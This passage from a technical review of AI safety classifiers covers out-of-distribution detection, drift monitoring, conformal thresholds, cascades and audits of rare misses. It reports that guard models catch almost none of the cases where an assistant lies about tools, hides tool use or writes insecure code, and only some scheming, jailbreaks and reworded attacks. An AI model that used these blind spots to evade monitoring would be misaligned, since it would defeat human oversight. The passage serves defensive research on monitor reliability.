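The right response also depends on why the input is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes between inputs that a system should handle but has not learned and inputs outside its intended use. For a European self-driving car, a rare European road sign belongs to the first kind and a Chinese sign to the second. A crisis message in a little-used dialect also belongs to the first kind. Rejecting it would fail the user, so the developer needs more training data.

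### Do these scores answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues object that the usual scores do not measure what a detector should establish, which is whether an input came from a different distribution. Distance scores measure whether the input produces unusual activations, and probability scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to give.

Detection can fail when a classifier has had no reason to learn what makes the new input different. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images barely better than chance (AUROC 0.537), because the network's activations for dogs and cats overlapped. To find the best performance possible for any score based on activations, they trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with a very large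 vision model, this classifier's error remained above 5% on a difficult set of new classes.

Real detectors did worse than this ideal, partly because they have no way to identify which directions in the activations matter. Choosing the best directions for each test set raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. Yoo and Skapars had the same problem with deception probes.

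Uncertainty is also an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar, because a classifier can be rightly uncertain about familiar inputs, such as photographs that contain several objects. Probability scores separated such photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95% of the sentence pairs in a second dataset as familiar. This is weaker evidence of failure, because the second dataset uses the same task and the model may have performed well on it.

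Estimating how probable an input is under the training distribution does not solve the problem either. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns 2 and −2 the same probability density, and using it to detect unfamiliar inputs gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Ranking inputs from low to high gives about 0.92 because the unfamiliar inputs tend to be higher, but choosing that ranking requires knowing something about them. By Bayes' rule, the detector needs the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), and the familiar data supply only the denominator.

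*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) attributes some poor results to faulty tests. One benchmark had counted a class from the model's training data as unfamiliar, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this as an addition to Li and colleagues' argument, and it too found a gap between ordinary detectors and ones with access to unfamiliar examples.

T3 suggests another reply. Its encoders learned from broad collections of text rather than a few safety labels, so they are more likely to represent whatever makes a new message different. Li and colleagues agree that broad pre-training helps. But it does not supply the missing half of the ratio, and T3's results on BeaverTails and XSTest show that much can still go wrong.

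### Conservative classifiers

The conservative classifier, an early proposal in AI safety, uses a ratio of this kind to make its decisions. It refers an input to a person when that input is much more likely in use than it was in training.

Suppose a developer knows that the classifier's errors cost at most 1 per input on average over the training distribution, but not which inputs the errors fall on. Handing an input over always costs *k*. The system accepts the classifier's verdict on input *x* with probability π(x) and hands *x* over otherwise. In the worst case, all the errors fall on a single kind of input. If that kind makes up a share p<sub>train</sub>(x) of the training distribution, each error could cost as much as 1/p<sub>train</sub>(x) without raising the average above 1. In use, the expected cost would then be p<sub>use</sub>(x)π(x)/p<sub>train</sub>(x). Keeping this at or below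 a limit *d* for every *x*, while accepting as many verdicts as possible, gives

π(x) = min(1, d · p<sub>train</sub>(x) / p<sub>use</sub>(x))

With *d* = 2, a kind of message that rises from 0.01% of training to 1% of use gets the classifier's verdict 2% of the time and goes to a person the other 98%. The total cost in the worst case is

d + k Σ<sub>x</sub> max(0, p<sub>use</sub>(x) − d · p<sub>train</sub>(x))

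and the developer picks the *d* that makes this smallest. A higher *d* accepts more risk of error in exchange for fewer referrals.

The rule requires estimates of how probable each message is in training and in use. Nearly every long message is unique, so counting how often each one appears cannot provide these estimates. A model trained to tell training messages from live ones could estimate the ratio of the two probabilities directly, but it would also pick up irrelevant differences. For example, if every message carried a date, the model would treat all live messages as unlike the training data.

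If a type of weapons request is as rare in use as in training, the ratio is 1, and with *d* at 1 or more the system always accepts the classifier's verdict. The guarantee still holds if the average cost is at most 1, but a developer has to estimate that average from a sample. A sample with no such requests provides no information about the cost of errors on them.

### A test on unfamiliar failures of language models

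A detector that measures the wrong thing can still be useful if it catches what the classifier misses. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested this with conversations in which an AI assistant misbehaved. Existing guard models may already have been trained on any known type of failure, so the team trained its own on 85,164 conversations that left out seven types. A language model checked samples of the training data for those seven types and flagged few examples, most of them in error.

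The team then combined each guard model with detectors of unfamiliarity:

S(x) = S<sub>guard</sub>(x) + λ S<sub>unfamiliar</sub>(x)

λ was set to the largest value that did not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so no unfamiliar failures influenced the choice. One detector used Mahalanobis distance on the guard model's activations. Another used perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. The table gives recall for guard models based on Gemma 2 9B, at a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

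| Type of failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
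| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar types | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 39% to 45%, but their average includes the familiar conversations. On the seven unfamiliar types alone, recall rose from 31% to 39% with both detectors. Almost all of that gain came from the four types that the guard model already caught fairly often. The two detectors together still caught almost no insecure code or lies about tools. Perplexity averages over every token, so a short false claim that a tool worked barely changes it, just as a short attack barely changes a probe's average over a long prompt.

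Taking the highest score from an ensemble of five guard models did not help. The ensemble averaged 29.5% on the unfamiliar types, slightly below a single model, because the five models gave nearly the same scores. Adding detection was more efficient than using a larger model. In the Qwen2.5 family, the best combination with a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter guard model on its own.

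The team also trained a guard model on more varied data, adding six of the failure types and testing on the seventh. To see whether variety itself helped, they compared this model's catches with the combined catches of guard models that had each trained on one added type. The model with varied training did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but there was little difference on most of the other types.

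Feng and colleagues tested for false alarms by translating 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them, the version with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the version with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's data cut its false alarm rate to 7.6% without lowering recall on the failures. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms, but developers first need to know which harmless messages are affected. Until then, the service would flag nearly everything that Swahili speakers write.

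Unusual harmless messages also make the comparison with the plain guard model less favourable to Mahalanobis distance. If 2% of harmless traffic were as unfamiliar as the Swahili conversations, the version with Mahalanobis distance would flag about 3% of all harmless messages, so it should be compared with a guard model whose threshold is loosened to flag 3% as well. Another method asked an instruction-tuned model how certain it was that the assistant had behaved well, and added its uncertainty to the guard model's score. This method flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations, but it raised average recall on the unfamiliar failures by less than 3 points, to 34.0%.

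## Can thresholds and error guarantees survive a change in the inputs?

A threshold that flags 1% of last month's harmless messages may flag a larger or smaller share of this month's. Developers could measure the change with labels, but very few live messages are labeled. A developer can still monitor the scores for drift, recalculate the threshold to allow for a shift, or pass doubtful messages to a better classifier.

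### Monitoring the stream of scores

A drift test checks whether recent scores, taken as a group, still look like scores from a period when the classifier worked. The sliding-window Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the latest *w* scores with a fixed reference set. If F(s) is the share of scores at or below *s*, the test measures the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max<sub>s</sub> |F<sub>recent</sub>(s) − F<sub>reference</sub>(s)|

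If 95% of the reference scores are at most 0.1 but only 70% of the recent ones are, D is at least the difference, 0.25. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit. The developer sets this limit by running the monitor on ordinary traffic to see how high D goes by chance.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, June 2026, since corrected) tested this monitor on four safety classifiers. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, public jailbreaks or prompts in Singlish. Testing each classifier with five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds gave 800 configurations. A detection counted as validated if the alarm came after the change and there was no alarm on a matching stream without the change. This happened in 694 configurations, or 86.8%. With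 a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 messages. The other 106 configurations had false alarms, either before the change or on the unchanged stream.

The test detected a constructed change in the scores, not a loss of accuracy. At a known point, the share of harmful prompts jumped from zero to nearly all. A classifier that correctly flagged all the harmful prompts would set off the alarm quickly, while one that scored them like harmless prompts would never set it off. Leong also streamed 22 attacks that had fooled one of the classifiers, and the monitor on that classifier failed in 38 of 40 runs. A change of only 22 prompts is hard to detect in any case, but the monitor raised the alarm in 14 of 40 runs on Llama Guard, which scored most of the attacks as dangerous.

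One of the five shifts placed harmful passages inside long harmless texts. The software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which left 200 of the 300 texts with no harmful passage. The monitor still raised alarms, so it was mostly reacting to the surrounding harmless text.

### Ten messages in a million

A drift test needs a large share of unusual traffic to detect a shift, because changing a share ε of the messages moves the true distribution of scores by at most ε. In a window of 100 messages, replacing one can change the test statistic D by at most 0.01, while the alarm limits in one of Leong's comparisons were 0.187 and 0.292. In a simulation, shifted messages had to make up about 20% of traffic before the monitor caught 80% of the shifts. If ten messages in a million are dangerous, only about one window in 1,000 would contain any.

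A longer window doesn't solve the problem. With a million scores in both the window and the reference set, D would exceed 0.0019 by chance about one time in twenty, and ten dangerous messages could move it by at most 0.00001.

Some tests add up small deviations over time instead of checking a single window. In Leong's simulation, one such test, CUSUM (cumulative sum), detected a shift in 4% of traffic after about 930 messages. That share is still 4,000 times the prevalence in the example. The shifted messages in the simulation also had unusual scores, and a dangerous message that scores like a harmless one would not add to the sum.

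Changes in harmless traffic can cause many more false alarms. When Leong set the alarm threshold using one source of harmless prompts and then mixed in code, creative writing and conversations, the share of streams with a false alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold using the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, however good or bad the classifier is. To keep the miss rate at or below α, a developer would:

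1. Score *n* dangerous messages that the classifier did not train on, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Calculate *k* = α(*n* + 1), rounded down.
3. Flag every message that scores at least as high as the *k*-th lowest of these scores. If *k* is 0, flag everything.

Suppose nine dangerous messages score 0.31, 0.52, 0.66, 0.74, 0.82, 0.88, 0.91, 0.95 and 0.97, and the developer will accept a miss rate of 20%. Then *k* is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the threshold is the second-lowest score, 0.52.

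The guarantee assumes that the next dangerous message is exchangeable with these nine, meaning that the ten messages were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new message's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The classifier misses the message only if that score is one of the two lowest, which has a probability of 2 in 10.

Strict guarantees need many examples. With fewer than 99 dangerous messages, a 1% limit makes *k* zero, so the classifier has to flag everything. To avoid this, a 0.1% limit needs at least 999. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the miss rate for one particular set of nine can be higher than 20%.

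The guarantee is also an average over kinds of danger. Suppose 10,000 dangerous messages include 100 requests for help with an unusual weapon. A classifier that misses all 100 and catches the other 9,900 has a miss rate of 1%. A guarantee that the miss rate is at most 1% therefore allows a 100% miss rate on a subgroup that makes up 1% of dangerous inputs, even if nothing has shifted. If those requests later grow to 10% of dangerous messages, the overall miss rate will be 10%. Calibrating on the subgroup separately would prevent this, but a 1% limit would require 99 examples of that subgroup.

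### Weighting the calibration data

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to inputs whose mix has changed. Each calibration message and the new message get a weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where q(x) is how common that kind of message is in use and p(x) is how common it is in calibration. The total weight is the sum of all these weights, including the new message's. The threshold is the highest score for which the calibration messages scoring at or above it hold at least a share 1 − α of that total.

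Suppose the kind of message that received the three lowest scores in the example becomes three times as common relative to the rest, and the new message is of that kind. Those three messages and the new one then have weight 3 each, and the other six have weight 1 each, for a total of 18. At the threshold of 0.52, the calibration messages that the classifier flags have a combined weight of 12, or 67% of the total, which is below the 80% target. Lowering the threshold to 0.31 raises the flagged weight to 15, or 83%, which meets the target, so 0.31 is the new threshold.

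Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They aimed for 90% of the prediction intervals to contain the true value, and without a shift 90.2% did. Changing the mix of test cases lowered this to 82.2%, and weighting raised it to 90.8%. Weighting also made the results vary more between random splits of the data, because uneven weights reduce the calibration set's effective sample size, commonly calculated as (Σw)²/Σw². In the example, this is 225/33, so the nine messages count as about seven.

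The correction works only for covariate shift and, like weighting in training, cannot help with kinds of input missing from the calibration data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers a similar correction for a change in prevalence.

Scores can also change when the input does not. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that coverage (the share of cases in which the method's set of answers includes the right one) fell from 90% to 74% when a language model was shown a unanimous wrong answer from other AI agents. Weighting by q(x)/p(x) could not correct this drop because the question had not changed.

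### When the weights collapse

Tibshirani and colleagues knew the true weights because they created the shift themselves. In practice, a developer has to estimate the weights, usually by training a simple model to tell calibration messages from new ones and converting its probabilities into a ratio. Leong did this using each safety classifier's internal representation of a message, a list of 768 to 4,096 numbers.

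With three of the four classifiers, the simple model perfectly separated the calibration messages from the new traffic. It scored every calibration message as completely unlike the new traffic, so each got the minimum weight Leong allowed, 0.1. Equal weights barely change the threshold, so the correction had almost no effect. The effective sample size did not reveal the problem, because it is highest when all the weights are equal.

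Leong used the more common form of conformal calibration, which gives each message a set of plausible labels and aims to include the true label 90% of the time. If the set contains both labels or neither, the system gives no verdict. The table shows how many percentage points of coverage the method lost in two of the shifts and how many weighting regained.

| Classifier | Lost, jailbreaks | Regained | Lost, paraphrases | Regained |
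|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 8.5 | 16.0 | 51.5 | 39.0 |
| Text-Moderation | 9.0 | 2.0 | 51.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 35.0 | 2.0 | 71.5 | 1.5 |
| ShieldGemma | 22.5 | 7.5 | 72.5 | 0.5 |

The losses would probably be smaller with ordinary calibration data, because all of Leong's calibration messages were harmless and all the shifted ones counted as harmful, so the label changed along with the inputs. The gains may also have come with less useful predictions. A method can raise coverage just by returning both labels, which always includes the right one but leaves the message unclassified, and Leong did not measure how often that happened.

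Compressing the representations to 32 numbers before estimating the weights partly restored coverage on the jailbreaks, raising it from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 numbers, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both models' weights did. Leong did not test whether compression restores coverage on the other shifts.

Some of the separation was probably due to overfitting. When Leong split messages from the same source at random, so that no shift existed, the simple model separated the two halves of Text-Moderation's data with 94% accuracy in training but did no better than chance on held-out messages.

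*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) had better results with weights estimated from representations of the prompts and regularised to keep them from becoming extreme. The method improved coverage under changes of subject in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Exam questions on different subjects share a format, so they probably overlap more than harmless prompts and jailbreaks do.

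### Declining to give a verdict

A selective classifier abstains when its confidence is below a threshold. If it would be right on a share *a* of all inputs without abstaining, and it answers only a share *c* of them, its accuracy on those it answers is at most min(1, *a*/*c*). For example, a classifier that is 95% accurate on all inputs could be perfect on the 90% it answers, but only if all its errors were among the 10% it was least confident about.

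Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the shortfall from this ideal to five causes: unpredictable labels, a classifier that is too simple, confidence scores that rank inputs in the wrong order, small samples, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. Methods such as temperature scaling do little to reduce the shortfall because they rarely change how inputs are ranked.

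Abstention can lower accuracy for a group that the classifier serves badly. For example, a classifier might receive 100 crisis messages in an unfamiliar dialect, correctly flag 40 with low confidence, and wrongly pass the other 60 with high confidence. If it abstains on the 40, its accuracy on the messages it answers falls from 40% to zero. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstention generally raised average accuracy but could widen the gaps between groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that sending uncertain cases to people is not neutral either, because uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups.

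### Cascades

A cascade passes the uncertain cases to a more expensive classifier. Kramár and colleagues paired their selected probe with a Gemini model, using two thresholds on the probe's score:

- At or below τ<sub>1</sub>, the system passes the message as safe.
- Between τ<sub>1</sub> and τ<sub>2</sub>, the Gemini model decides.
- At or above τ<sub>2</sub>, the system flags the message.

The cascade called Gemini 2.5 Flash for about 8% of inputs and had a lower weighted error than either the probe (2.64%) or Flash (2.04%) alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. That cascade probably called Flash less often, since calling it for 8% of prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as calling it for all of them, if every prompt cost the same. Calling Flash more often than in the best setting increased the error, presumably because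 the probe was right about some prompts that Flash got wrong.

The improvement is uncertain because the error bars for most settings overlap and the researchers found the best setting by plotting results on the test data. They also say the cascade missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, but the plot they cite shows the weighted error, which depends mostly on false alarms in ordinary traffic.

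McKenzie and colleagues measured their cascade by AUROC. They ranked messages by the probe's score, sent the *k*% closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores for those messages. Sending 40% of messages to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B worked as well as sending it all of them. In general, cascades matched the larger models with a third to a half of the compute. Even a 1-billion-parameter model that did worse than the probe when used alone improved the combined result. No cascade beat the best model in the comparison, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

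The median was a sensible place to look for uncertain messages because half of each test set was high-stakes. In traffic with ten dangerous messages in a million, the median message is ordinary and harmless. Sending the middle 40% for a second check would mean checking 400,000 of those million messages and skipping the highest-scoring 30%, which should contain most of the dangerous ones. A service would need to choose which messages to send by score instead.

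### Messages the second classifier never sees

If the probe scores a dangerous message at or below τ<sub>1</sub>, the cascade passes it, however good the second classifier is. With r<sub>2</sub> as the second classifier's recall on the dangerous messages it receives,

recall = P(score ≥ τ<sub>2</sub> | dangerous) + r<sub>2</sub> · P(τ<sub>1</sub> < score < τ<sub>2</sub> | dangerous)

The cascade's recall can't exceed the share of dangerous messages that score above τ<sub>1</sub>. The Gemini probe missed 42% of the cyberattacks reworded as stories, and Flash alone missed 21%. If 30% of the stories scored below τ<sub>1</sub>, the cascade would miss at least 30%, which is worse than using Flash on everything. The published weighted error does not show how many scored that low.

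A cascade loses further recall if the second classifier must confirm every flag, because it will reject some correct ones. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs, so the second classifier removes fewer false alarms than it would if its errors were unrelated to the first's. The paper recommends a second classifier that comes from another provider or uses different evidence.

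The simplest remedy is an asymmetric pair of thresholds, with τ<sub>1</sub> low enough that the first stage passes only the messages it scores as very safe. Kramár and colleagues compared a symmetric band around the probe's usual threshold with two thresholds set separately, and call the symmetric version suboptimal. How low τ<sub>1</sub> should be depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm or a second check. Suppose a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, and a second check is a hundredth as bad as one false alarm. If the second classifier is nearly always right, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above one in a million. When ten messages in a million are dangerous, the first stage should therefore pass only messages that are at most a tenth as likely to be dangerous as the average message. This requires accurate probabilities for the lowest scores, which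 few classifiers provide.

Random audits select inputs regardless of the first classifier's score. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that learn the correct label only for inputs they send on, such as an activation probe with a second stage. Its method sends each input on with a fixed probability ε and weights each label it obtains by 1/ε, so that the labelled inputs represent the full set. It keeps adjusting the threshold using these labels. For *T* inputs, the paper sets ε to T<sup>−1/3</sup>, so a million inputs would require auditing 1%, or about 10,000.

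The method guarantees expected coverage close to a chosen target without assuming exchangeability, but it requires that an adversary not adapt to the system's choices. Skalse and colleagues also prove that choosing cleverly which inputs to audit cannot improve on this guarantee in the worst case. But the guarantee applies to the average over all inputs, so getting ten dangerous messages wrong in a million inputs lowers coverage by only 0.001 percentage points.

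Suppose the first classifier misses one dangerous message in a million, and the service can run 10,000 extra checks. If the missed message scored just below the threshold, lowering τ<sub>1</sub> enough to check 10,000 more messages will include it. If it scored among the safest half, the lower threshold won't reach it. A random audit of 10,000 messages has a 1% chance of including it in either case. The asymmetric threshold is better at catching near misses, while the audit can eventually reveal a kind of danger that the first classifier scores as safe. If one message in a million is missed this way, a 1% audit would include one about every 100 million messages.

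A third remedy is to run a cheap second model on every message. Leong tested this on 49 harmful prompts with added text that made DeBERTa score them as safe. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini flagged 41 of them (83.7%), but 63.3% when the prompts were in Spanish. It also flagged 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts. At the reported price, checking a million harmless prompts would cost about $33 and produce about 7,000 false alarms. The attacks were built to fool DeBERTa, so the results may not carry over to natural shift.

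The second stage can also fail by returning nothing. When Leong limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens per reply, they used every token on hidden reasoning and gave no valid score for any of 100 prompts. With 500 tokens, they scored nearly every prompt. OpenAI's o3 needed 46 tokens to score half of a set of simple harmless prompts, but 117 to score half of a set of harmful prompts with attack text added, so a limit that looks adequate on ordinary traffic may fail mainly on dangerous messages. If the software treats an empty reply as "safe", the cascade will pass every message that gets one.

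## How can a very small failure rate be measured?

An audit of random traffic can find dangerous messages that a classifier passed. Usually it finds none, and the developer then has to work out how many the audit could have missed.

### The rule of three

Suppose a classifier fails on a share *p* of inputs, and a tester draws *n* inputs independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

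(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a failure.

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures. If one test fails, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests, so the tester would need about 4.7 million tests in total.

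A test that bounds the miss rate must use only dangerous inputs. If a classifier catches all 300 dangerous messages in a test, its miss rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. Conformal calibration needs only 99 examples because its guarantee is less strict.

The tests also have to be independent. Suppose a tester rewords 30 requests 100 times each, and the classifier either catches every version of a request or misses every version. The 3,000 prompts then give only as much information as 30 independent tests, so the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

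Even with three million independent tests, the bound covers only the distribution that the tester sampled, because *p* is an average over that distribution. Suppose a classifier misses every request written in a certain invented code, and one message in ten million is such a request. A sample of three million messages has a 74% chance of containing none, and the resulting bound of one in a million is correct. If the code becomes popular and these requests rise to one message in 10,000, the failure rate will be at least 100 times the bound.

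### Auditing recall

In the earlier example of a service with a million messages, the classifier flags 10,009, of which 9 are dangerous. To estimate recall, the service also needs to know how many of the 989,991 unflagged messages are dangerous. Reviewers check a random 10,000 of these and find no dangerous ones.

By the rule of three, at most about 3 in 10,000 unflagged messages are dangerous. That allows 0.0003 × 989,991, or about 297 misses, so recall could be as low as 9/(9 + 297), or about 3%. If the classifier had missed only one message, its recall would be 90%, and the audit would most likely have had the same result. Even with 200 misses, an audit of this size has a 13% chance of finding none.

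A convincing audit would have to be very large. To show that recall is at least 50%, reviewers must rule out ten or more misses. If they check a share *f* of the unflagged messages, the chance of overlooking all ten is (1 − *f*)<sup>10</sup>, which falls to 5% when *f* is 26%. They would therefore have to read about 256,000 messages and find no misses. Showing that recall is at least 90% would require reading about 769,000.

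Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise only 80% of the dangerous messages they read, the bound rises from 297 to about 371. If they wrongly mark one harmless message in 1,000 as dangerous, they will report about ten misses in the sample, which scales up to 990 in the full traffic. Rereading everything they marked as dangerous takes little work and removes most of these false alarms, but it can't recover the dangerous messages they overlooked.

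### Checking some messages more often than others

Stratified sampling divides the unflagged messages into groups and checks a larger share of the groups where misses seem likely. Let N<sub>h</sub> be the number of messages in group *h*, n<sub>h</sub> the number checked and m<sub>h</sub> the number found to be dangerous. The estimated total number of misses is

M = Σ<sub>h</sub> N<sub>h</sub> · m<sub>h</sub> / n<sub>h</sub>

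Suppose the reviewers spend 8,000 of their 10,000 checks on the 20,000 unflagged messages with the highest scores, and the other 2,000 on the remaining 969,991. They find eight dangerous messages in the high-scoring group and none in the rest. The estimated number of misses is 20,000 × 8/8,000 + 0 = 20, so recall is about 9/29, or 31%. A random audit of the same size would have an 82% chance of finding none of 20 misses.

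How much stratification helps depends on where the misses are. The table assumes 20 misses in total. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true number.

| Location of the 20 misses | Random audit finds none | Standard error | Stratified audit finds none | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the high-scoring group | 82% | 44 | under 0.1% | 5.5 |
| 18 in the high-scoring group | 82% | 44 | under 0.1% | 32 |
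| All in the low-scoring group | 82% | 44 | 96% | 98 |

Two low-scoring misses are enough to remove most of the gain in precision. If all the misses have low scores, the stratified audit is less precise than the random one, because it moves most of its checks away from low-scoring messages, where the misses are. The upper bound is also weaker, since the low-scoring group could still contain about 1,455 misses even if 2,000 checks find none.

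Importance sampling does the same thing without fixed groups. Let p(x) be the probability of drawing message *x* at random from the traffic, and q(x) the probability of drawing it under a scheme that favours suspicious messages. With d(x) equal to 1 for a dangerous message and 0 for a harmless one, the estimated rate is

(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> d(x<sub>i</sub>) · p(x<sub>i</sub>) / q(x<sub>i</sub>)

The weight p/q corrects for the uneven sampling. On average, each draw contributes Σ<sub>x</sub> q(x) · d(x) · p(x)/q(x), and q cancels to leave Σ<sub>x</sub> d(x) · p(x), the true rate. In the random audit, each miss the reviewers find represents 99 misses in the traffic. A miss that was 50 times as likely to be drawn represents only about two, so the estimate is much less noisy.

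The cancellation requires *q*(x) to be above zero wherever a miss could occur, and very small values also cause problems. Suppose *q* follows the classifier's score, and one dangerous message scores so low that its chance of being drawn is a hundredth of the average. About one audit in 9,900 will find the message and count it as 9,900 misses, while the rest will count it as zero. The estimate is correct on average but wrong in nearly every audit, and a sample that doesn't include the message contains no sign that anything is missing.

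A partial remedy is to draw half of the messages at random and half by score. No weight can then exceed 2, so the estimate is never much worse than one from a random audit half the size. The developer can also choose messages by a signal that doesn't depend on the classifier's score, such as user reports.

### Rare outputs in small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several ways to estimate probabilities too small to measure by random sampling. They estimated how often a language model would rank a particular token as the most likely next one, given random inputs from a specified distribution. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words, with each token drawn independently. To get close to the true probabilities for comparison, they ran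 the models on 2<sup>32</sup> random inputs (about 4.3 billion). They then tested the methods on tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, allowing each method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling. One makes each input token more or less likely according to its average effect on the target's raw score. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter together.

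The other two methods don't need to find an input that triggers the target. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's raw score and the highest raw score, then calculates how often the gap would close. The more complex one splits each activation vector into the part along one important direction and the rest. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns *n* observed vectors into *n*<sup>2</sup> artificial ones. This is valid only if the two parts vary independently.

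Wu and Hilton scored each estimate *q* of a true probability *p* with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table gives the average loss, where lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
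| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but none of the methods was accurate. A method would get a loss of 1.48 if it overestimated every probability by a factor of about eleven, or underestimated every one by a factor of nearly four.

Those losses also make the methods look better than they would in practice. Many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They repeated the comparison on the same models with a loss that stays finite at zero. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling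 often found no triggering input and returned zero, which a developer could easily mistake for a sign that the model is safe.

Parulekar and Liu also tested a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one activation vector in ten passes a first level, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on, six levels give a probability of one in a million. The method keeps the vectors that pass each level, copies them and varies the copies before testing them against the next level. It needs a model of how activations are distributed, and errors in that model can bias the result.

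Recombining activations tended to give estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. The splitting method had less bias but more scatter. It generally did as well or better when the loss function weighted overestimates and underestimates equally, but worse when underestimates carried a heavy penalty. A developer worried about underestimating the failure rate might reasonably prefer recombination.

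These techniques could in principle measure a guard model's miss rate, because a guard model's verdict is a single token. If every input came from a distribution of dangerous messages, the probability of the token "safe" would be the miss rate. But importance sampling needs p(x), the probability of each message under that distribution, and nobody can specify that probability for real weapons requests. Wu and Hilton avoid this problem by sampling tokens independently, which makes p(x) known but produces text that no user would write.

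Estimating a failure rate without finding a failure is still an attractive idea. Wu and Hilton mention a program that returns a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled string of fixed length. Finding an input that produces a given string is practically impossible, but the probability of that string is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. An equivalent method for classifiers would estimate the rate of misses that no red team had found. Recombining activations is an early attempt at this, but its estimates stopped getting more accurate as the sample grew, so its assumption of independence must have been wrong.

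### Forecasting from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how a model would behave over many queries from its behaviour on far fewer. A language model's output is partly random, so a query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. They call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A query with an elicitation probability of one in a million looks safe in any ordinary test, but knowing that probability is more informative than knowing only that the test found no failure.

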